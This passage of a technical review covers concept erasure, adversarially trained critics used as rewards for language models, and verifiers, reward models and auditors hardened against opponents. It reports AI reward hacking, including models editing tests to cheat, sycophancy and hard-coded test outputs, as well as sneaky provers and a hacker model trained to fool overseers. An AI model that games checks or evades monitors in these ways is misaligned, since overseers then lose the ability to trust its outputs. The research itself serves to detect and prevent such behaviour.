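LEACE does not depend on a probe's margin, but it has a different problem when the task and concept are correlated. Suppose the task label w and the concept z are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they match 90% of the time. If the representation is (w, z), LEACE outputs (w − 0.8z, 0). The first coordinate averages zero for both values of z, as the guarantee requires. But among examples with w = +1, it is 0.2 when z is +1 and 1.8 when z is −1, so anyone who knows the task label can recover the concept with a linear classifier.

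He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. The covariance between representation and concept is the average covariance within the task classes plus a part due to differences between those classes. If task and concept are correlated and the classes still have different means, the second part is not zero. A global eraser makes the total zero, so at least one class must keep some covariance to cancel the second part. SPLINCE has the same problem because it is designed to preserve the difference between the classes.

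Even perfect nonlinear erasure can leave a representation that reveals information about the concept when combined with the task label. If the task and concept are correlated, a representation that is independent of the concept but still carries task information must provide further information about the concept once the task label is known. This can also happen without correlation. In the opening example, a is independent of z, but if b is the task label, a and b together determine z exactly.

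TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes only the covariance within each task class. In the 90% example it outputs (w, 0.8w), which adds no information about z beyond what w gives. It no longer hides z from someone who sees only the representation, because w matches z 90% of the time. Within-class erasure is therefore the right target if the designer accepts that people may infer the concept from the task label. Otherwise, the representation cannot fully serve the task.

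The test used 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes appeared in 39% of images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. The diagnosis alone is enough to rank a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. After LEACE, attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the embeddings scored below 89% across all patients. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, with similar leakage within each class.

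### Choosing the attackers

The attackers in a test should be at least as capable as whatever will use the representation. Linear attackers may be enough if the only user is a fixed linear layer, but if later network layers or outside recipients will process the representation, the test needs nonlinear attackers, including some from a different family than the one in the eraser's objective. Testing kernelized erasure with only the matching kernel would have missed the 97% attack.

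A powerful attacker can also fail because it is hard to train. Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers, without Obliviator's second step, and neural-network attackers scored no better than chance on its representation. An SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% on the same representation, so the encoder had scrambled the concept without removing it. When they compressed the representation using the second step, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. They therefore also check whether a large network can fit the concept labels on its own training data. If it can't, the classes probably overlap, which is better evidence of removal than a failure on new data alone.

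He and colleagues fit the eraser on one set of people, train attackers on a second and test them on a third. They also give some attackers the true task label, since a recipient may have it. These are the conclusions that different results allow:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A linear probe is at chance on the data used to fit LEACE | None, because the formula guarantees it |
| A linear probe is at chance on new people | That probe fails, but nonlinear or within-class attacks may succeed |
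| An attack does better than the task label alone | The representation reveals more than the task label does |
| An attack does no better than the task label alone | Leakage within task classes remains possible |
| Attacks within each task class are at chance | The attackers tested found nothing |

A claim that accuracy is "close to chance" should also come with a sample size. Saillenfest and Lemberger's test set had about 100,000 biographies, so the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points. An accuracy of 55.9%, when guessing gives 53.5%, therefore shows a small but real leak.

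Neither a failed attack nor a critic that performs at chance sets an upper limit on the information that remains. Only a proof that the representation is independent of the concept would cover every attacker, and none of the trained methods here provides one. A low HSIC can't substitute for such a proof, because training estimates HSIC from a finite sample with a kernel of limited sharpness. As Akbari and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate is reliable only if the dependence varies smoothly, so it could miss a concept encoded in very fine detail.

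## Rewarding a language model with a critic trained alongside it

In an image GAN, the critic's gradient passes through each pixel into the generator, because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. A language model's output is a sequence of discrete words. A small change to the model's parameters shifts the probability of each possible word but does not change the words already sampled. The critic's gradient therefore cannot pass back through the text to the model, so gradient reversal does not work.

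Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the critic's score as a reward. The model samples several responses to one prompt, the critic scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), weights each response by its advantage:

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These advantages don't show which words made the fourth response better. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

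*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this use of a critic for policies that imitate an expert. The critic receives a state and the action taken in it, and estimates whether the pair came from the policy or the expert. The policy's reward is higher when the critic classifies its actions as the expert's. With an ideal critic, the method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state, while also favouring varied actions. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the learned reward may not be the expert's true reward, even when it is good enough for the policy to match the expert's behaviour.

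### Learning to pass for a teacher

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. When a company sells access to the teacher but keeps its probabilities private, developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses, so the student never trains on text it generated itself. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which instead rewards the student for responses that a critic classifies as the teacher's.

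The critic starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one score per response. Its loss is

log(1 + e^(−(teacher's score − student's score))),

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the teacher's is one point higher. Like the relativistic loss for GANs, it compares real and generated examples in pairs. Training has two stages:

1. For one pass through the data, the student trains on the teacher's responses while the critic learns to tell the two models apart.
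2. For two more passes, the student samples eight responses to each prompt and GRPO uses the critic's scores as rewards. The critic keeps training on these responses, each paired with the teacher's.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models trained on 200,000 prompts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, graded answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher's answers scored 51.7.

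| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's responses | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison. But the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD and 319 after fine-tuning, while the teacher's averaged 329. This difference in length is easy to detect, so the student could still be distinguished from its teacher. The extra length may also have raised the student's scores.

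Ye and colleagues also tried a critic that they trained on a fixed student and then froze. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With GAD, the student showed no sign of gaming the critic this way over thousands of steps.

A simple calculation suggests why updating the critic matters. If a feature appears in 30% of the teacher's responses and 20% of the student's, an ideal critic gives a response with that feature a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 of coming from the teacher, so the student learns to use it more. If the critic keeps training as the student changes, this probability falls to 0.5 when the student reaches 30%, and to 0.25 if it reaches 90%. A frozen critic still assigns 0.6, so it keeps rewarding the feature however common it becomes.

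Warming up both the critic and the student helped. The 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0 without the critic's warm-up, and to 49.7 without its own. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9 when the critic classified responses one at a time. Doubling the critic's size did not raise the score. These differences are small, and the results have no error bars.

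### Keeping live accompaniment varied

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody, choosing each chord before receiving the note it will accompany. When fixed models that judge harmony supplied the reward, the chord-playing model learned to repeat a few safe chords. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

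To fix this, they trained a critic to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The critic sees only the chords, so it judges whether they are realistic, while the harmony reward measures how well they fit the melody. The total reward includes the term −log(1 − D), where D is the critic's estimate of the probability that a sequence came from a real song.

A critic that improves too quickly gives a reward that the policy cannot raise. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the critic only once every five policy updates for the first 200. After that, they updated it only when the average reward it gave over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which for a single sequence corresponds to D = 0.63. In total, they updated the critic 67 times in 1,000 policy updates.

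In the results below, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is an estimate of the number of distinct patterns.

| Chords | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no critic | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with critic | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Across three random seeds, the gain in diversity was several times the spread between runs, while the gain in harmony was only slightly larger than the spread. Twelve experienced musicians rated the system above an earlier one, ReaLchords, on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. ReaLchords had less training data and no bonus for varied choices, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to the critic alone.

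Doubling the critic's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. The critic also did not prevent all reward gaming. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of hand-written penalties, the policy produced sequences that were not valid chords, even though the critic was still part of the reward.

### Combining a critic with a verifier

Some tasks have an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Training on this check alone makes answers correct but does not constrain their other qualities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) multiply the result of the check, 0 or 1, by a critic's estimate of the probability that the output came from a set of demonstrations.

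On a bug-fixing task, training on both the tests and the critic raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole functions. Training on the critic alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, so the critic had learned what human fixes look like but not which ones work.

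To evaluate the stories, another language model compared each one with a human story. The generated stories' win rate rose from 2% to 22%. Training without the critic gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The critic received summaries of the stories because a critic trained on full stories relied on length and caused large swings in story length.

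The third task was Countdown-Code, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target and returns its solution and the file that tests it. The model can cheat by editing the tests. When trained with the check alone, the model cheated in over 96% of responses, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help at any strength tried. With the critic, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

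Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of the run with the critic. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to recognise it as typical of the model. This is the same correction as in the calculation for GAD, and it depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest. Here a tenth of them contained cheating. An ideal critic would stop discouraging cheating once the model cheated at that rate, so the critic's objective alone does not guarantee a rate as low as 1%.

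Multiplying the two rewards also worked better than adding them on Countdown-Code, though adding them worked about as well for bug fixing. If the rewards were added, a response that cheated would earn 1 from the check even when the critic gave a probability of 1 that it came from the model. With multiplication, it would earn nothing.

### Reference answers as the only supervision

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) dropped the automatic check in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning, needs only prompts with good reference answers. The critic reads a prompt and a final answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is one of the references. This probability is the language model's only reward. Training skips the critic's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, to keep it from getting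 too far ahead of the language model.

They tested the method on three tasks with exact answers, using the checker only to measure results. Critic sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Fine-tuning on the answers | Reward from exact checker | Smaller critic | Larger critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6) | 94.9% (4) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7) | 87.8% (32) |
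| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8) | 81.6% (32) |

A number has almost no style, so a critic can separate right products from wrong ones only by learning something about multiplication. The critic did give higher scores to answers closer to the correct product. In the first two rows, the larger critic's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained for longer with the critic than with the checker. The results therefore show that the critic can match an exact reward, given more training.

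When every attempt at the chemistry task fails, the checker scores them all zero, but the critic can still rank them. This may explain why the critic did better than the checker on this task, although plain fine-tuning did better than both.

Larger critics helped here but not in GAD. The rule for skipping critic updates may explain the difference, since GAD updated its critic at every step, but neither study tested this.

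A model trained with this method also wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. Evaluators received one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. Biomedical researchers chose wrongly 55% of the time (±9 points) when the trained model wrote the abstract, compared with 44% for the same model before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as judges chose wrongly 35% of the time for the trained model's abstracts and 1% or less for those of the commercial models.

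These abstracts came to include preliminary findings that motivated the proposed experiments. Since the model had only a title to work from, it must have invented them. The critic rewards such findings because real grant abstracts contain them, but it cannot check whether they are real. Bou and colleagues propose giving both networks real results in future work.

Training was also unstable. The critic's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the generator found features the critic could not yet detect, then recovered. Its accuracy on earlier abstracts stayed high because it kept training on them alongside the new ones. Otherwise, a critic can lose its ability to detect an old feature and the generator can start using that feature again, much as the Dirac-GAN returns to its earlier states.

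### Judges that approve everything

A single language model can both generate answers and judge them, which avoids running a second model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) pairs each prompt with a checklist of requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points. The reward is the share of items that the judge approves.

When the same parameters generate and judge answers, training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues found that accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether instructions were followed, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They attribute the drop to the judge sharing the generator's blind spots and to an objective that does not distinguish better answers from more lenient judging.

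They combined three remedies:

1. The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces noise in the reward.
2. The judge also trains on examples with known labels and on recent responses where its votes were fairly clear.
3. A penalty lowers the rate of approval on items that received some approving votes in responses that failed overall.

With known labels, three votes and a strong penalty, accuracy reached 74.8%. It rose to 75.6% with a weaker penalty, 76.3% with recent responses added, and 77.0% with eight votes. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that training would stay stable for the 400 steps of the original collapse.

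Separate judges with fixed parameters did much better. After 500 steps, accuracy was 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. A frozen copy of the starting model, used as a separate judge, left accuracy at 73.8% after 200 steps. That judge was too weak to improve the generator, but it didn't lower accuracy either, which suggests that sharing parameters caused the collapse. For tasks with clear requirements, a strong frozen judge may be safer than a weak one that keeps changing.

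### Verifiers that reject everything

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite collapse in mathematics training without answer labels. A common approach samples many solutions to each problem and treats the most frequent answer as correct. As training makes the solutions more alike, the model becomes confident in the mistakes they share. In the study, the share of correct rewards under this approach fell from about 95% to 80%.

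They therefore also train the model as a verifier. It learns to approve solutions that reach the majority answer and reject those that reach a rare one. Training skips any problem where the verifier does not approve most of the majority-answer solutions it checks.

When Pan and colleagues added majority voting to an existing method that verifies and revises answers, the verifier came to reject almost every answer, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They think the verifier learned mainly from the solutions labelled wrong, because those varied widely while the ones labelled correct resembled one another.

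CoVerRL uses equal numbers of both and avoids the collapse. It also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

Averaged over four benchmarks, CoVerRL reached a final accuracy of 38.7% on one model, compared with 33.0% for training on majority votes alone. On two other models, the figures were 35.3% against 29.4% and 45.8% against 41.1%. Updating the verifier was essential, since freezing it lowered the first model's accuracy on one benchmark from 71.9% to 64.6%, about the same as with majority voting alone. The trained verifier still caught only about half of the wrong solutions it checked, and the rest could become training labels.

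### Noisy tasks in self-play

In self-play, a model also writes its own training tasks. A proposer invents problems that are hard for the current solver, which tries to answer them. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the solver had to predict the output of short Python programs. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

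One experiment compared a reward for matching the true output with a reward for agreement, which is the share of 16 sampled answers that match a given answer. The untrained model scored about 14%.

| Solver's reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| True output | 71% | below 1% |
| Agreement | 67% | below 1% |

With the agreement reward, an answer given by 12 of the 16 samples earns 0.75 and one given by all 16 earns 1, whether or not it is right. The reward for a behaviour rises as the behaviour becomes more common, whereas an updated imitation critic lowers that reward. Without the gate, the solver's samples soon agreed on wrong answers almost every time. With the true-output reward, the cause was instead that the data filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the "true" output was partly noise.

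A second experiment supports this explanation. Pu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one output. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no gate, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the problem worse. The proposer wrote cleaner programs, and the solver reached a false consensus on them sooner.

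They also let the gate admit a fixed share of the failed programs. At 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed. Held-out accuracy was still 65% when the gate admitted 20% of failed programs, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. Comparing the reward with an independent measure during training can therefore give early warning of such a drop.

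The exact threshold is uncertain. A run with a 5% leak from the start ended at 67%, but another that began leaking 5% only after step 150 had fallen to 42% by step 450. The gate is also outside supervision, because it relies on running the programs, and many tasks have no equivalent check.

### When updating the critic helps

Updating a critic corrects reward gaming when the update uses information that the main network cannot change, such as a teacher's responses, real songs or labelled examples. The critic can then penalise whatever the main network has started to overuse. If the labels come from the model's own votes or approvals, an update can move the standard towards the model's current behaviour, so that the reward rises without the model improving. *CoVerRL* is an intermediate case because it relies on the model's majority answers, but these are right often enough for a poor verifier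 to learn something from them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that joint training keeps the evaluator's judgements relevant as the policy changes, but warns that the policy and evaluator can both settle on a new, hidden form of gaming. It treats human preference data from outside the system as a strict requirement.

The outside information can also come in without retraining the critic. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept a reward model based on preferences between answers and added a language model that periodically reads the policy's recent responses. This language model writes penalties for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge applies them to every response.

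In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and improved benchmark results. The gains remained after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found. The method depends on the language model detecting a bad habit and classifying it as bad.

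## Training an overseer against an opponent

An overseer is a critic that developers intend to keep, unlike most of the critics described so far, which shape the main network and are discarded when training ends. It judges another model's outputs, for example by accepting or rejecting solutions to mathematics problems or scoring a chatbot's answers. The overseer has to stay reliable while that model optimises against it, because the model can learn to produce any kind of answer that the overseer overrates. Developers can prepare an overseer for this by training it against an opponent that searches for such answers.

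### Completeness and soundness

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic game for yes-or-no questions. A powerful prover receives the problem and sends a message to a weaker verifier, which then answers. The verifier's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

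The game borrows from complexity theory, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Two properties define a good verifier:

- **Completeness:** whenever the correct answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** whenever the correct answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes.

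Accepting every claim makes a verifier complete but unsound, and rejecting every claim does the reverse. Completeness requires only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, so experiments can refute soundness but cannot establish it.

### Why the order of play matters

A player in this game "moves" by settling on its parameters, and whoever moves later can adapt to the earlier choice. Anil and colleagues illustrate the effect with a tiny problem. The answer is yes half the time, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can be honest, sending 1 for yes and 0 for no, or it can always send an uninformative 2. If the verifier never gives any answer more than 99% probability, the prover's average loss in bits is:

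| Prover's messages | Verifier adapts to the prover | Verifier has already committed to accepting only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always 2 | 1.00 | 6.64 |

When the prover moves first and is honest, the verifier can catch every false claim, and the prover loses more on those than it gains on the true ones. If the prover sends 2 instead, the verifier can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. When the verifier moves first and accepts only the message 1, the prover does best by being honest.

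Anil and colleagues extend this to eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and in when the players learn which problem they face. They assume that at least one of the available verifiers is complete and sound.

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Verifier moves first, then the problem appears (two versions) | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both move together, then the problem appears | Complete and sound equilibria exist, but so do bad ones |
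| Prover moves first, verifier second, then the problem appears | The prover hides what it knows |
| Problem appears before the verifier moves (four versions) | The verifier fixes the answer to that one problem and never learns to check |

The verifier-first versions work because a verifier that accounts for the prover's best reply can reach zero loss only with a complete and sound rule, since any other rule leaves it wrong on some problem. When the verifier and prover move at the same time, they can also settle into a state where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones, so neither can improve by changing alone.

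Ordinary alternating gradient updates correspond most closely to the version of the game in which the prover and verifier move simultaneously, so training may end in one of that version's bad equilibria. The verifier's accuracy during training does not rule this out, because the verifier may have learned a quirk of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the verifier and keep training the prover against it. They also optimise the messages directly, without a prover network.

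The experiment used small images that each contain one red or blue plus sign. The prover always claims that the plus is blue, and the verifier can look at only a few patches of the image, which the prover's message helps it choose. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim from a newly optimised prover. The verifier trained in the game rejected all of them, as well as 99% of the directly optimised false messages. Both verifiers accepted every true claim. The paper's tables label these figures precision, but they must be the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision. The results come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that did best on this same test, so a typical run would probably do worse.

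### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues adapted the game to language models from the GPT-4 family that solved school mathematics problems. They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. When a model was trained only to reach correct final answers, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

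In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trained by reinforcement learning in two roles, which a prompt assigned at random. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it scored highly.

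Kirchner and colleagues first gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, whether its role was helpful or sneaky. When they tried a reward that prioritised the role over the verifier's score, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles. A very small classifier could tell them apart, so the verifier could do well in training by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. Under the fixed-penalty reward, the same kind of classifier was close to chance by the last round.

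To test the verifiers, they trained new sneaky provers that shared no parameters with the helpful one. These provers took more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

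A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and the solutions degenerate, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems.

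The human test used 75 people and almost 16,000 judgements. As training progressed, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain some of the fall.

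OpenAI reports that the helpful prover, which was trained for legibility, gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax and note that their design may exaggerate it. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so any pressure to write clearly also constrained its reasoning.

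### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier loss of accuracy at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy after the game and 80% after training for correctness. They use separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. The solver first trains only to get answers right and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites each of its solutions in a form that the verifier can check.

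The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and argue for it convincingly. In the sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier trains on the output from both roles.

This required changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues had required the helpful prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct answers. A solver can then fail on hard problems without breaking the protocol, as long as the verifier rejects those failures. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-first equilibria of the new game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

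With Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on 1,024 mathematics problems was:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which nearly eliminated the loss in accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because the prover in that game had to write a proof without reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

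The experiments used only small models and did not test the explanations on people, and nobody has yet shown that a translator helps a human checker. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. "Faithful" here means only that the translator's answer matches the solver's. The translator may justify that answer by a route the solver never took, which is acceptable for checking whether the answer is right but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the solver reached it.

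### Reward models and the answers they overrate

Verifiers for mathematics can learn from problems with known answers, but reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and they can be badly wrong about responses unlike those. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model as an opponent to find such responses. The opponent earns reward when the target reward model scores its response above an ordinary one and a second reward model scores it very low.

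Each successful attack then becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, with an ordinary answer of above-average score as the preferred response. A new reward model is trained from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs. After two rounds, the opponent could no longer find weaknesses.

The opponent was also effective against three leading reward models of the time, which gave high scores to text without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle. Human annotators judged the opponent's response worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model.

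The main benefit came when Bukharin and colleagues trained chatbots on the hardened reward model. The chatbots kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before their quality declined. In a simulation where a larger reward model defined true quality, their best score was only slightly higher than with an ordinary one. The overall score on a standard benchmark for reward models rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark barely reflected the difference in robustness. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

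The second reward model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. In the simulation, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative one on the opponent's responses (−0.70). Large disagreements are therefore a useful warning. But like the groups of judges that Afrin and Shihab studied, the two models can share an error, and the opponent gets no reward for finding one.

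*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by leaving the reward model unchanged and adding an auditor. The auditor is a small network, or probe, that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response is good or exploits a flaw in the reward model. It trains against a "hacker" model that tries to score highly with the reward model without being detected by the auditor. Developers then freeze the auditor and use it to reduce the reward for suspicious responses while training the real policy.

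The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means tricks such as hard-coding a program's expected test outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Test gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
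| Reward model hardened by the disagreement method | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same hacker's responses, so the improvement did not come from the data alone. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen auditor is safe to use because the hacker was explicitly trained to evade it, while ordinary policy training puts less pressure on it. The table supports this for sycophancy, which stayed near its starting level, but test gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

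An auditor's skill also depended on what it had trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect padded answers, and those trained on padded answers could detect sycophancy, with ranking scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.55 and 0.62 when only the training or only the evaluation involved test gaming.

### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this kind of transfer more systematically. They studied reward models together with the models that search engines use to find and rank passages, since all of them score text. Failure can therefore be clearly defined as a text that should lose getting the higher score after an attack.

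For reward models, three of the attacks edit a rejected response for up to 512 steps or until it outscores the preferred one. They use random changes to letters and words, word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible substitutes suggested by another language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the reward model.

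| Reward model's adversarial training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible substitutes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training included random edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal word vectors. It gave the broadest protection, but it had no examples of plausible substitutes, and that attack still succeeded 97% of the time, though the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83. Among models that rank search results, training against random edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

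Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller limit on the number of edits would have made all the models look much safer. Any low reported attack rate may likewise mean only that the tester gave up too soon.

Even partial robustness helped later policy training. Chatbots trained on the combined reward model drifted less from their starting behaviour than those trained on the ordinary one. In one setting, a language model judge preferred their answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the other chatbots' answers in 42.6%. In another, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These gains are small but statistically significant.

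### Comparing overseers with erasure critics

The share of wrong answers that one opponent gets past an overseer is a lower bound on the share that the best possible opponent could get past it. Even if training reduces that share to zero, a stronger or different opponent could still succeed. An opponent's failure therefore does not show that an overseer is sound, just as a critic at chance does not show that a concept has been removed. The cooperative verifier of Anil and colleagues worked well with its training partner but accepted every false claim from the next prover. The combined reward model resisted inserted sentences but failed against plausible substitutes.

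A stronger opponent can succeed just by searching longer. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 would fool an overseer. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen wrong answers would miss the flaw 37% of the time. A policy that samples 10,000 wrong answers during training would almost certainly produce one that fools the overseer, and reinforcement learning would then make similar answers more common.

Overseers nonetheless have some advantages over erasure critics. Erasing a concept that correlates with the task unavoidably hurts task performance, but a verifier never has to reject right answers in order to reject wrong ones. With ground-truth labels, each successful attack also becomes a training example whose label stays correct however the opponent changes.

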